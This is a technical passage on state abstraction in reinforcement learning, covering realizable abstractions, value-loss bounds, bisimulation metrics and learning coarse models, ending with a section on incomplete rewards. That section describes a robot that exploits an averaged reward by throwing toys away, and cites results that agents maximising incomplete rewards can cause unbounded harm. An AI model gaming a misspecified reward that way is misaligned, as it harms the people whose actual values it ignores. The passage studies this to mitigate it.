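Abel and colleagues build the coarse model from the fine one, but a person's coarse model already has its own transition probabilities, and the agent needs to know whether its options can achieve them. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) defines this relation between the options and the coarse transitions.

Suppose the agent enters the block of x at fine state s and follows option o until it leaves. Two quantities describe what happens:

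- D(y|s,o) is the discounted probability that it leaves for block y, with an exit after t steps weighted by γ^t.
- G(s,o) is the discounted reward it expects to collect before leaving.

In the coarse model, the corresponding event is repeating the coarse action ā until the coarse state changes. With coarse discount factor γ̄, summing over the number of repetitions gives

D̄(y|x,ā) = γ̄ P̄(y|x,ā) / (1 − γ̄ P̄(x|x,ā))

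Ḡ(x,ā) = R̄(x,ā) / (1 − γ̄ P̄(x|x,ā))

A coarse model is perfectly realizable if every coarse action ā in a block x has an option o such that D(y|s,o) ≥ D̄(y|x,ā) for every other block y and G(s,o) ≥ Ḡ(x,ā), from every fine state s where the agent can enter x. Such a model never overestimates what the agent can do. A coarse model is admissible if every option has a coarse action whose D̄ and Ḡ are at least as high as the option's D and G, so it never underestimates what the agent can do.

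In the parcel example, the best discounted probability of delivery is 0.890 on the dry road and 0.863 on ice. The coarse figure for "undelivered" is realizable only if it is at most 0.863 and admissible only if it is at least 0.890, so the person's own figure for "fast", 0.878, is neither. Cipollone and colleagues also define a looser version of realizability that averages over the places where the agent is likely to enter. If three quarters of deliveries are on dry roads, the average is 0.883, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.84 per attempt.

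Where the agent enters a block often depends on where it came from, so the coarse transition probabilities may depend on the previous coarse state as well as the current one. Including the previous state doesn't help if two entrances from the same neighbouring block are far apart. In a grid that Cipollone and colleagues describe, the agent needs 11 steps to cross a block from one entrance and 21 from the other. With γ = 0.95, the discounted exit probabilities are 0.57 and 0.34, and no single coarse value is both realizable and admissible.

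### Why homomorphisms qualify, and what else does

Cipollone and colleagues state that every homomorphism is admissible and perfectly realizable. To realize a coarse action, the agent uses a matching fine action at every step until it leaves the block. At each step, its reward and its probability of moving to each other block are exactly those of the coarse action.

Their proof of admissibility assumes that an option takes only one coarse action within a block, and the claim fails without that assumption. Suppose a block has two fine states, "left" exits to one neighboring block with probability 0.5, "right" exits to another with probability 0.5, and each failed exit moves the agent to the other fine state. An option that goes left in one fine state and right in the other uses both exits, and neither coarse action has figures as high as the option's for both. This doesn't undermine the agent's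 plan, because Ravindran's theorem shows that no such option can beat the best coarse policy.

Some realizable models have no homomorphism. Cipollone and colleagues give an example with three states in a row, s0, s1 and s2, and a single action that moves the agent one state along. The agent starts in s0 and earns 1 per step for ever once it reaches s2. Merging s0 and s1 violates the transition equation, since s1 leads straight to s2 and s0 doesn't. But let the merged state lead to s2 with probability γ/(1 + γ) and to itself otherwise. The discounted exit probability is then

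(γ²/(1 + γ)) / (1 − γ/(1 + γ)) = γ²

which is exactly right for a journey of two steps. With γ = 0.9, the coarse chance of moving on is 0.474 per step. The coarse model gets the duration wrong, since it allows journeys of one step or of ten, but it gets the discounting right. It works only for that discount factor, and only because the agent always enters at s0.

### What the guarantee covers

If a coarse model is admissible and perfectly realizable, the options that realize its best policy form an optimal fine policy. Realizability alone is enough to ensure that the agent earns at least the coarse forecast. If the options may fall short by up to α in reward and β in exit probability, both multiplied by 1 − γ, an admissible model has a value loss of at most

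(α(1 − γ̄) + β|S̄|) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

where |S̄| is the number of coarse states. The number of fine states doesn't appear, so the bound also applies to infinite fine models. It grows quickly with the shortfall, however. With three coarse states, both discount factors at 0.9, α = 0 and β = 0.001, it is 3, when the largest possible value is 10.

The guarantee assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Reaching a block sooner or more often than forecast can reduce the total reward if that block has a penalty, but not if no block has a negative value. A person who states penalties should first add a constant to all rewards, including those after the task ends, and then rescale them to that range.

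The coarse discount factor γ̄ may be lower than the fine one, γ, which makes planning easier because the distant future matters less. But if the agent can leave some block in k steps, an admissible model needs γ̄ to be at least γ^k, so a block that it can leave in one step rules out any reduction. A block where it can earn the maximum reward at every step also rules out any reduction. This supports the common intuition that coarse planning helps most when moves between blocks are slow and rewards are rare.

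### When a coarse action has no faithful counterpart

The definitions suggest diagnosing a faulty coarse action by computing the best exit probabilities the agent can achieve from each fine state where it can enter the block, and comparing them with the coarse figures. If the agent falls short from only some entrances, the person can split the block, or the agent can offer the action only where it works. If it falls short from all of them, the coarse probability is too high or the assumed duration is too short. After correcting the figure, it is worth asking the person whether they still want the same plan, because they may have chosen it for a result the agent can't deliver.

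A coarse reward can also be too high. Cipollone and colleagues' algorithm learns each option by maximising the reward inside the block while keeping the exit probabilities close to those in the coarse model. If the option earns much less than the coarse model predicts, the algorithm lowers the coarse reward and plans again. It can't correct the state map, and it assumes that the coarse model's exit probabilities are achievable.

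An option can match its description and still serve the person badly if the agent learned it from a reward that differs from the person's. In Ravindran's example, the training reward for an option that collects an object penalizes crossing the middle of the room, so the agent learns to take a detour, although going straight across would be better for the task as a whole. The designer should check that the option's training reward agrees with the person's reward, including on the value of the state where the option ends.

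The agent may also have actions that match nothing in the person's model. A robot that can hand the parcel to a neighbour has to classify the handover as "deliver", "wait" or something new. If it chooses either of the first two, the handover gets a reward that the person intended for something else. If it classifies the handover as new, the lookup has no reward for it, and the robot has to ask the person or leave the action out.

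## Estimating the loss when the conditions hold only roughly

Real systems seldom meet the conditions for a lossless transfer exactly. An agent that plans in the fine model with the lifted reward still loses nothing, but one that carries out the coarse plan may lose something. The mismatch between the coarse and fine transition probabilities gives an upper bound on this loss. The bound is easy to compute, but in the parcel example even a careful version is about fifteen times the true loss.

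### Deriving a bound

A lifted reward is the same throughout each block, so if it is the reward the person wants, the coarse model can be wrong only about transitions.

The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This is how much probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let e be the largest such distance between a fine state's probabilities of moving to each block and the coarse model's:

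e = max_{s,a} ½ Σ_y |P_φ(y|s,a) − P̄(y|φ(s),a)|

Let Δ be the highest coarse optimal value minus the lowest. Replacing the coarse model's probabilities with the true ones for a given fine state and action moves at most e of the probability. Moving all of the probability would change the expected coarse value of the next state by at most Δ, so moving e of it changes that value by at most eΔ.

Now lift the coarse values to the fine model, so that V(s) = V̄*(φ(s)). The coarse Bellman update leaves V̄* unchanged, and the fine update differs from it only in the probabilities, so one fine update changes V by at most γeΔ. The next update changes the result by at most γ times as much, and so on. The changes add up to at most

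γeΔ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γeΔ/(1 − γ)

If every update uses the lifted policy's action, the values converge to V^π. If every update uses the best action, they converge to V*. Both are therefore within γeΔ/(1 − γ) of the coarse forecast, and within twice that of each other:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γeΔ/(1 − γ)

The loss is zero when e is zero, as it is for any homogeneous partition. Since e does not depend on the reward, it has to be measured only once, and only Δ has to be recomputed for each new coarse reward.

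### The bound in the parcel example

The coarse model gives "fast" a success probability of 0.8, but the true probability is 0.9 on the dry road and 0.5 on ice. "Slow" has no mismatch, so the largest mismatch, e, is the gap of 0.3 for "fast" on ice. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 5.4 × Δ.

Coarse values range from 0 when the episode is over to 1 on delivery. Using this full range, Δ = 1, gives a bound of 5.4, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 1. But a delivery attempt can lead only to "undelivered", with value 0.878, or "delivered", with value 1. The mismatch only shifts probability between these two states, so we can set Δ to the difference between their values, 0.122, which lowers the bound to 0.66. The true loss is 0.045 on ice and zero on the dry road.

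Most of the remaining gap comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. That factor applies when the agent meets the same mismatch at every step forever, but half of all fast attempts on ice succeed, so the expected discounted number of attempts is only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82. Using 1.82 instead of 10 gives a forecast error of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.122 × 1.82 = 0.060, which is the difference between the forecast of 0.878 and the true value of 0.818.

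The bound also doubles the forecast error to cover the case where the lifted policy does worse than forecast and the best policy does better. On ice, both do worse than forecast, the lifted policy by 0.060 and the best policy by 0.015, so the true loss is the difference, 0.045.

To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 with the same Δ, e would have to be about 0.023, which means the coarse success rate must be within 2.3 percentage points of the true rate on both roads. Such a bound is most informative when the mismatch is tiny, or when it recurs at almost every step and the agent can't recover from its effects.

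A higher discount factor can raise the bound while lowering the true loss. With γ = 0.99, the range between the two states shrinks to 0.012 and the bound rises to 0.74, but the true loss falls to 0.006, because delivery in two attempts is worth almost as much as delivery in one.

If the agent can evaluate the lifted policy in the fine model, it can bound the loss more tightly without solving that model. It computes how much it would gain in each state by deviating from the policy for one step, then divides the largest gain by 1 − γ. On ice, one slow attempt followed by fast ones is worth 0.851, a gain of 0.033 over the lifted policy's 0.818, so the loss is at most 0.33.

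### Published bounds

The closest published result is by Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*. An approximate homomorphism has a state map and an action map, like an exact one, but its coarse model averages over fine state-action pairs that need not agree. The theorem draws on Whitt's 1978 work. With no reward error, the loss is at most

2γeδ/(1 − γ)²

where δ is the range of the coarse rewards. This is the bound derived above with Δ replaced by δ/(1 − γ), the largest range of values that such rewards could produce. It requires no planning in the coarse model, but for the parcel it replaces a range of 0.122 with one of 10.

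Ravindran and Barto point out that almost any two MDPs are related by some approximate homomorphism, so the existence of one doesn't guarantee a small loss. They also note that the true loss can be zero even when the bound is large. Suppose that in the two-by-two grid from the previous section, as in one of their grids, moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and moving north with probability 0.8, and that the goal cell has a reward of 1. Every shortest route needs one successful move in each direction, so all of them are equally good and the coarse plan has no loss. Yet e is 0.05, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 9.

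The weights also affect the bound. With equal weights on the two roads, the coarse success rate for "fast" would be 0.7 and e would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. If the weights come from how often the agent visits each fine state, Ravindran and Barto recommend recomputing the bound as those frequencies change.

Even-Dar and Mansour prove that the loss is at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ), where ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions and V_max is the largest possible value. No similar guarantee holds if ε is only the largest single difference. Suppose one fine state leads to any of 1,000 coarse states with equal probability, and another leads to any of 1,000 different ones. No single probability differs by more than 0.001, but the two states have no possible successor in common. In Even-Dar and Mansour's construction, one set of successors leads to a permanent high reward and the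 other to nothing, so merging the two states can lose almost all the value, however small the largest difference is.

Abel and colleagues give two bounds in their 2016 paper, for rewards between 0 and 1. If the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². If their rewards and their probabilities of moving to each block differ by at most ε, it is at most

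2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of fine states. This second bound has an awkward property. If the agent's model distinguished 1,000 positions of a delivered parcel on the doorstep, the bound would grow more than 200-fold, although the positions make no difference to the delivery.

*Lost in abstraction* (Starre, 2025) proves a bound that depends on the number of coarse states, |S̄|, instead and has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ). When the reward is exact, the bound is 2γη|S̄|R_max/(1 − γ)², where η is the largest difference between a fine state's probability of moving to any one block and the coarse model's. Abel and colleagues' proof of the earlier result treats all fine states in a block as equally valuable, which is only approximately true, but their bound still holds because Starre's is smaller.

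### The tightest general bound

All these results are related to the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced to bound the error when an agent evaluates a policy in an inaccurate model. For rewards between 0 and 1 and no reward error, the lemma limits the forecast error to γe/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this with

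1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

and prove that no smaller bound in terms of e and γ is possible. The value loss is at most twice this.

The usual proof allows up to e of the probability to be misplaced at each step and adds these errors together, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions. At least a share 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)^t remains after t steps.

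Their lemma compares two models with the same states, but it can also be applied to a coarse model. One can build a second fine model that chooses the next block using the coarse probabilities, then chooses a fine state inside that block using the original relative probabilities. The partition is homogeneous in this second model, and the distance between the two fine models is still e.

In the worst case, one state earns 1 at every step forever and another earns nothing, but the model wrongly gives the first state a probability e of moving to the second at each step. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the true value of the first state is 100 and the forecast is about 50, so an error of one percentage point per step halves the forecast. The old lemma's bound on the error is 99, almost twice the actual error.

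In this example, the forecast bound γeΔ/(1 − γ) is exact, because the model's own values range from 0 to about 50. For the model without the leak, Δ would be 100 and the bound would again be 99, so it is worth computing both bounds and using the smaller one.

For the parcel, most general bounds are far above anything the agent could earn:

| Bound on the value loss | Result for the parcel |
|---|---|
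| True worst loss | 0.045 |
| 2γeΔ/(1 − γ), with Δ over "undelivered" and "delivered" | 0.66 |
| 2γeΔ/(1 − γ), with Δ over all coarse states | 5.4 |
| Abel and colleagues, similar optimal action values | 10.4 |
| Lobel and Parr, doubled for the value loss | 14.6 |
| Ravindran and Barto | 54 |
| Even-Dar and Mansour | 120 |
| Starre | 162 |
| Abel and colleagues, similar models | 2,960 |

The general formulas have to allow for a reward of 1 at every step, which would be worth 10 in total, but a parcel earns its reward only once. The smallest result in the table comes from the calculation that uses the most information about the problem.

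Lobel and Parr use the same method to improve the bound for options whose rewards and exit probabilities are close to those of the best options. With 100 fine states, γ = 0.9, exact rewards and an error of 0.001 in each exit probability, the earlier bound is 10, the largest possible value, and the new bound is about 5.

### Compression and lost value in experiments

Abel and colleagues measured how much value is lost in practice when states with similar optimal action values are merged. They solved five small problems with γ = 0.95, then went through the states in random order and merged those whose action values differed by at most ε, weighting all fine states in a block equally. They repeated this 20 or 200 times per setting, depending on the problem.

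In a ten-state chain, merging reduced the number of states without any loss. In a grid with hidden mines, the loss was very small. In a taxi problem with 626 states, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.025 reduced the number of states without losing value, but raising it further did lose value. At ε = 0.025, the theoretical bound on the loss is 20, the largest value possible with γ = 0.95, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there even though the actual loss was zero.

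The loss grows differently in different tasks. In the taxi task, the agent receives no reward unless it delivers its passengers, so merging two states that it needs to tell apart can eliminate the entire reward. In random MDPs with 100 states, many policies are nearly optimal, and value fell smoothly as ε rose. No two of those states had identical action values, so exact merging did not reduce the number of states.

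Because the merging started from the solution, these experiments show how far a problem could be compressed but not how to save the work of solving it. They also didn't test merging by similar transition probabilities, which is closer to checking coarse states that a person has defined.

### Distances between states

The number e describes a whole partition. To decide which states to merge, it is more useful to have a distance between each pair of states. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced bisimulation metrics for this purpose in 2004. In one common form, the distance satisfies

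d(s,t) = max_a [ |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + γK_d(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a)) ]

K_d is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where each amount moved from state u to state v is multiplied by d(u,v). Because d appears on both sides of the formula, one starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle. Two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them.

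The Kantorovich distance takes into account how similar the destinations are, so when two actions lead to different but nearly equivalent states, it counts only a small difference where total variation would count the full one. But the metric depends on the reward and has to be recomputed when the person wants something new.

A bisimulation metric can still greatly exaggerate a difference in value. In the parcel example, the undelivered states on the dry and icy roads have optimal values of 0.890 and 0.863, only 0.027 apart, but the distance between them is 0.737. The probability that "fast" leads to delivery is 0.4 higher on the dry road than on ice, and the metric weights this difference by the distance between "delivered" and "undelivered on ice", which is 1.863. That distance is large because the metric adds the difference in immediate reward, 1, to the difference in later reward, 0.863,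 although the two have opposite signs and mostly cancel in the values.

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, define a metric that also matches actions. They first measure the distance between two state-action pairs:

δ((s,a),(t,b)) = |R(s,a) − R(t,b)| + γK_d(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,b))

For every action in s, they find the closest action in t, and for every action in t, the closest in s. The largest of these smallest distances is the distance between the states. It is zero exactly when some homomorphism merges them. (The paper multiplies the two terms by constants that keep all distances at or below 1.)

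In the original two-by-two grid, where moves always succeed, the bisimulation distance between the two middle cells is 1.9, but their homomorphism distance is zero because the reflection matches their actions. Taylor and colleagues prove that the homomorphism distance is never larger than the bisimulation distance and still bounds the difference in optimal values. They also use it to tighten Ravindran and Barto's bound by replacing total variation with the Kantorovich distance.

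### Choosing which states to merge

Taylor and colleagues pick a state at random, merge it with every state within a distance ε, and repeat with the states that remain. The chosen state represents its block, and each action in a merged state takes the label of the closest action in the chosen state. In the unscaled form above, the coarse and fine optimal values differ by at most 4ε/(1 − γ). For bisimulation metrics, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).

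Both metrics were tested on a cross with a rewarded centre and four arms of six cells each, where moves go in the intended direction with probability 0.8. Halving ε for the homomorphism metric made the guarantees comparable. As ε grew, the homomorphism metric quickly grouped the 25 cells into about six or seven blocks, close to the natural division into the centre and one block for each distance from it. The bisimulation metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although these can behave quite differently.

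When states are merged by similarity, each state in a chain may be close to the next while the two ends are far apart. Even-Dar and Mansour's algorithm has this problem. It links states with similar rewards and removes a link whenever the two states differ too much in their probabilities of moving to the connected groups. Once no more links need removing, each connected group becomes a block. If the longest chain in any group has D links, the error can be as large as Dε.

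When such a chain reaches √|S| links, the algorithm stops and returns the original model. Its output is therefore either exact, with at most 2√|S| times as many states as the smallest ε-accurate model, or no larger than that model, with an error of up to √|S| × ε. For 10,000 fine states, these limits are 200 times as many states and an error of 100ε, so the guarantee is weak.

A person's coarse states usually come from their concerns, not from a search for similar states. The distances can still show which fine state is furthest from the rest of its block and is therefore the best candidate for a separate coarse state.

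### Learning the coarse model from data

So far, the coarse probabilities have been exact averages over known fine ones. An agent that only observes coarse states has to estimate these probabilities by counting, which adds a sampling error. The usual formulas for that error assume independent samples, but samples from a block can depend on each other.

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show this with four fine states and one action. Block A contains states 1 and 2. State 1 moves to block B with probability 0.6 and to block C with probability 0.4. State 2 moves to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6. B always returns to state 1 and C always returns to state 2.

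Starting from state 1, the first departure from A leads to B with probability 0.6, and the second with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Both lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first move to B returns the agent to state 1, where the next departure again leads to B with probability 0.6. If the departures were independent, this probability would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312.

According to Starre, the usual proofs fail when samples come from different distributions and also depend on each other. The samples here come from fine states with different probabilities, but if they were independent, they would still converge to the average of those distributions. In an ordinary MDP, the samples can be dependent, but they all come from the same distribution, and the standard inequalities still apply.

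Starre and colleagues restore a guarantee by comparing each outcome with what the agent should have expected in its actual fine state. They score the outcome 1 if the agent lands in B and 0 otherwise, then subtract the true probability that the agent would land in B from that fine state. The agent can't compute this difference, but a proof can use it. Given everything that happened before, each difference is zero on average, so the differences form what is called a martingale difference sequence. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far the sum of such a sequence is likely to be from zero, without requiring independence.

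For N visits to a coarse state and action, let ε be an allowed error in the estimated probabilities, measured as the sum of absolute differences. The chance of exceeding it is at most

2^|S̄| × e^(−Nε²/8)

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. With independent samples, the exponent would be −Nε²/2, so dependence costs roughly a factor of four in data. For three coarse states, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 4,060 samples instead of 960.

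In the parcel example, using only the first attempt from each delivery can require fewer deliveries than using every attempt. If each delivery starts on a road drawn independently, the first attempts are independent of each other, and using only those requires 960 deliveries. Using every attempt requires 4,060 dependent samples. An agent that always goes fast makes 1.33 attempts per delivery on average, so collecting that many takes about 3,050 deliveries.

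The estimate converges to a coarse model whose weights reflect how often the agent acted in each fine state. The loss bounds hold for any weights, but more data can't remove the underlying mismatch. In the parcel example, the two roads differ by 0.4 for "fast", so the mismatch is at most 0.4 whatever the weights. A sampling error of 0.1 adds at most 0.05 in total variation, so the total is at most 0.45, and further deliveries reduce only the 0.05.

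Starre and colleagues apply the result to R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by assuming that unfamiliar actions earn the maximum reward. The number of steps it needs grows polynomially with the number of coarse states rather than fine ones, but its return may fall short of the best by an extra amount that depends on the mismatch. When the reward is exact, this amount is 3 × T(T − 1)/2 × η|S̄|, where T is roughly the number of steps before a good policy's quality becomes apparent. With T = 10, three coarse states and η = 0.01, the shortfall could be about 4 out of a maximum ten-step return of 10. This guarantee applies when the states in each block have similar transition probabilities. Earlier work had shown that R-MAX can lose its guarantee when blocks group states by similar optimal action values.

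### Refining the coarse model during learning

A coarse model that is too crude for the final plan may still be good enough to start with. Rosas splits the error of a partly learned coarse solution into two parts:

error in the optimal values ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

The learning error is how much one more Bellman update would change the coarse values. The abstraction error is the largest expected distance between a fine state and the states that stand for it, measured with a distance that matches actions as Taylor and colleagues do. Once the learning error is as small as the abstraction error, more planning at the same level helps little, so the agent switches to a finer model.

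The finer models come from rate–distortion theory, which studies how much information a compressed description must keep to stay within a given error. Here the information is about fine states and actions, and the error is the average distance between a state-action pair and the pair that represents it. Rosas tested the method with γ = 0.95 on three standard tasks and recorded the first model whose policy was optimal:

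| Task | Fine state-action pairs | Share kept by an exact homomorphism | Effective share kept by the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 95.2% | 31.8% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 1,165 | 20.1% | 13.3% |

Exact bisimulation saved nothing on any of them. The adaptive method saved mostly by merging states in Four Rooms. In Taxi, it saved mostly by merging actions, since picking up and dropping off passengers matter in only a few places.

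The last two columns measure slightly different things. The homomorphism figures count coarse pairs, while the adaptive figures give an effective number of pairs, calculated from the information kept. This effective number can be lower than the number of pairs in use. Finding the first optimal model also requires knowing the optimal return.

Rosas also tested the method on a ring of up to seven computers that fail more often when their neighbours are down. As the ring grew, the method kept a smaller share of the information while still reaching 99% of the full model's return. It mostly kept information about local patterns of failure, such as how many neighbouring computers were down.

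These experiments all used exact distances computed from a known model. For larger problems, researchers train neural networks to estimate similar distances from samples. Rosas suggests using these learned distances, including MICo. However, an estimated distance supports the bound only if it is at least as large as the differences it is meant to limit.

The experiments also switched models based on the average distance, but the theorem requires the largest distance. If every fine state has equal weight in the average, the largest distance can be as high as the average times the number of fine states. With 400 states, an average of 0.01 guarantees only that no distance exceeds 4.

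## When the person cares about differences inside a coarse state

The tests and bounds so far are based on the assumption that the coarse reward covers everything the person cares about. If the person also cares about details that the coarse states leave out, an agent can pass all of those tests and still do harm.

Suppose someone wants a child's room to be tidy. The coarse state "room tidy" covers two fine states. In one the toys are in storage, which is worth 1 to the person, and in the other they are in the bin, which is worth −4. An untidy room is worth 0. When people in this household tidy up, they store the toys 90% of the time and throw them away 10% of the time, so the average value of a tidy room is

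0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5

The person states a reward of 0.5 for "room tidy", so the lookup gives a robot 0.5 whether it stores the toys or throws them away. If throwing them away takes 0.2 less effort, the robot does so every time, even though that outcome is worth −4 to the person.

Transition probabilities can't reveal the problem. If the room is equally likely to stay tidy in both cases, the partition is homogeneous and partition refinement leaves the block whole. The coarse model forecasts the stated reward exactly, and the robot's plan is optimal for it. (A room without toys would probably stay tidy for longer, which would make the bin even more attractive.)

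### Coarse rewards as conditional averages

The figure of 0.5 follows a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for the desirability of a proposition A. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* gives it as

des(A) = Σ_S P(S|A) des(A & S)

where the propositions S divide up the ways in which A could be true. Here A is "the room is tidy", and the two ways are "the toys are in storage" and "the toys are in the bin". The choice of division doesn't matter. Dividing "in storage" further into "in the box" and "on the shelf" leaves the desirability of a tidy room at 0.5.

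The desirability of a tidy room depends on the probability q that the toys end up in the bin. It equals 1 − 5q, which falls to zero at q = 0.2. With the robot in charge, q is 1. The lifted reward still assigns the old average to every fine state in the block, which amounts to replacing des(A & S) with des(A).

Leonard Savage's older theory of decisions has a related difficulty. Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* describes an act in Savage's system as a function from states of the world to consequences. Anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with one probability distribution over states and one utility for each consequence. Savage knew that people decide in "small worlds", simplified versions of a "grand world" that includes everything they care about. A consequence in the small world, such as "the room is tidy",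 is a gamble in the grand world. Savage wrote that he could not formulate criteria for selecting small worlds and believed that the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

For a given reward, it is possible to say when the two evaluations agree. Let U(s) be the person's true value for fine state s. An act a then has the expected values

coarse: Σ_x P(x|a) R̄(x)

fine: Σ_x P(x|a) Σ_{s: φ(s)=x} P(s|x,a) U(s)

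They agree for every act if the inner average equals R̄(x) whichever act led to x. That holds if the person is indifferent between the fine states in each block, or if no act changes the mix of fine states in it. Otherwise they agree only if the errors in different blocks happen to cancel. The household's own acts never changed the mix much, so the person had no reason to notice that 0.5 was an average. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents Jeffrey's theory as an improvement on Savage's because Jeffrey's covers cases in which states depend on acts. This is such a case once a robot chooses where the toys go.

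### Bounding the loss from an incomplete reward

Suppose the lifted reward is never more than δ away from the person's true reward. Under the two rewards, the value of any policy then differs by at most δ/(1 − γ). As with errors in the transition probabilities, the loss can be up to twice that:

value loss ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

This holds even for an agent that plans perfectly in the fine model. If the robot tidies only once, the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. The largest error is 4.5, the difference between 0.5 and −4, so the bound is 9. The true loss is 4.8, the difference of 5 between the two fine states minus the effort saved. If the robot tidied a room at every step with γ = 0.9, the bound would be 90 and the true loss 48.

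Accounting for the signs of the errors gives a tighter bound. The lifted reward is 0.5 too low for stored toys and 4.5 too high for discarded ones, so a single choice can lose at most 5, the difference between errors of 4.5 and −0.5. Choosing a different coarse reward doesn't help much, because any single number is at least 2.5 away from at least one of the true rewards, 1 and −4.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proves the same kind of bound for an agent that evaluates policies using a learned reward for the first n steps and a learned value function after that. As n grows, the bound approaches 2δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest error in the learned reward.

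All such bounds need a limit on the error in every state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that in many realistic cases the stated reward is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states. The person in the tidy room might know that the worst case for toys is −4, but not the worst case for everything else a robot could do to a room.

### Rewards that leave out an attribute

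Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, an incomplete reward eventually causes unlimited harm. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits the attributes jointly, and each attribute has a lower bound. The robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes this reward.

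If the world settles into a fixed state, every attribute that the robot's reward leaves out ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it a little more and use the resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

Reaching the lower bound is not always disastrous, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is. Take any level of utility u, and suppose that the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. One of these states then has the highest robot reward. But from that state the robot can still gain reward by reducing an unmentioned attribute, provided the attribute can fall far enough. The new state has more reward than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. If the condition holds for every u, only the lower bounds limit the loss.

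Suppose x is the tidiness of a home and y is the condition of its toys, both measured from today's level, with x + y ≤ 0. Let utility be −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further decline hurts more than the one before. Today's utility is −2. A robot whose reward depends only on x will raise x by pushing y down to its lower bound. If that bound is −1, utility falls to −3.1, and if it is −3, utility falls to −20.1. But if utility were x + y, the robot could keep trading the toys' condition for tidiness forever without lowering utility. The set of feasible states with a given utility would then be unbounded, so the theorem's condition would fail. The condition is also necessary, in the sense that whenever it fails, the robot can maximise some incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

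The theorem's conditions are strong. All attributes must compete for the same resources, but many details in a block take no resources to preserve. If storing toys took less effort than throwing them away, the robot would store them without any instruction. The harm must also be able to keep growing, and in the tidy room it stops at −4. The theorem describes the long run, and utility can rise for some time first.

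Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender. Its designers' utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. If the recommender maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, utility first rises and then falls, ending at about 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20. The harm from over-optimisation is limited because negative attributes also use up resources, so pushing diversity below zero would leave less for revenue and engagement quality.

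In other models, the outcome depends on the size of the errors or the agent's ability. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses selecting ever more strongly for a measure equal to the true goal plus an error. Selection stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, but becomes useless or harmful if the reverse is true. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a short description of what people want can produce an improvement.

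### Splitting the block and asking

The obvious remedy is to split "room tidy" into "toys in storage" and "toys in the bin" and ask the person what each is worth. If the person gives storage a reward of 1 and the bin a reward of −4, the robot stores the toys.

The agent could have to ask a great many questions, since ten yes-or-no details give 1,024 possible fine states in one block. However, a coarse average stays correct as long as the mix of fine states stays the same, so the agent can ask only about details whose frequency its plan would change. In the tidy room example, the plan raises the share of discarded toys from 10% to 100%, so the agent should ask about the toys. It doesn't need to ask about the curtains if they are open as often as before. People who can't put a number on each case may still reveal its value through feedback.

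Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model repeated asking as a person who replaces the robot's reward at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before the person can react. The person can guarantee no loss only by switching the robot off at once. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can do better by always naming the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. Small improvements in the robot's reward then improve utility too.

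If the robot can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, the person can name the most and least valuable attributes at each step, and the process converges to the best possible state. Convergence requires diminishing returns, a person who knows the current trade-offs, and a robot that changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Holding a large, unknown set of attributes constant is also hard.

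### Using the worst value in the block

A cautious person could state a reward of −4 for "room tidy". The robot's plan would then be worth at least as much as that reward predicts. But an untidy room is worth 0, so the robot would never tidy up, and the person would lose the 0.5 that the household's usual habits provide.

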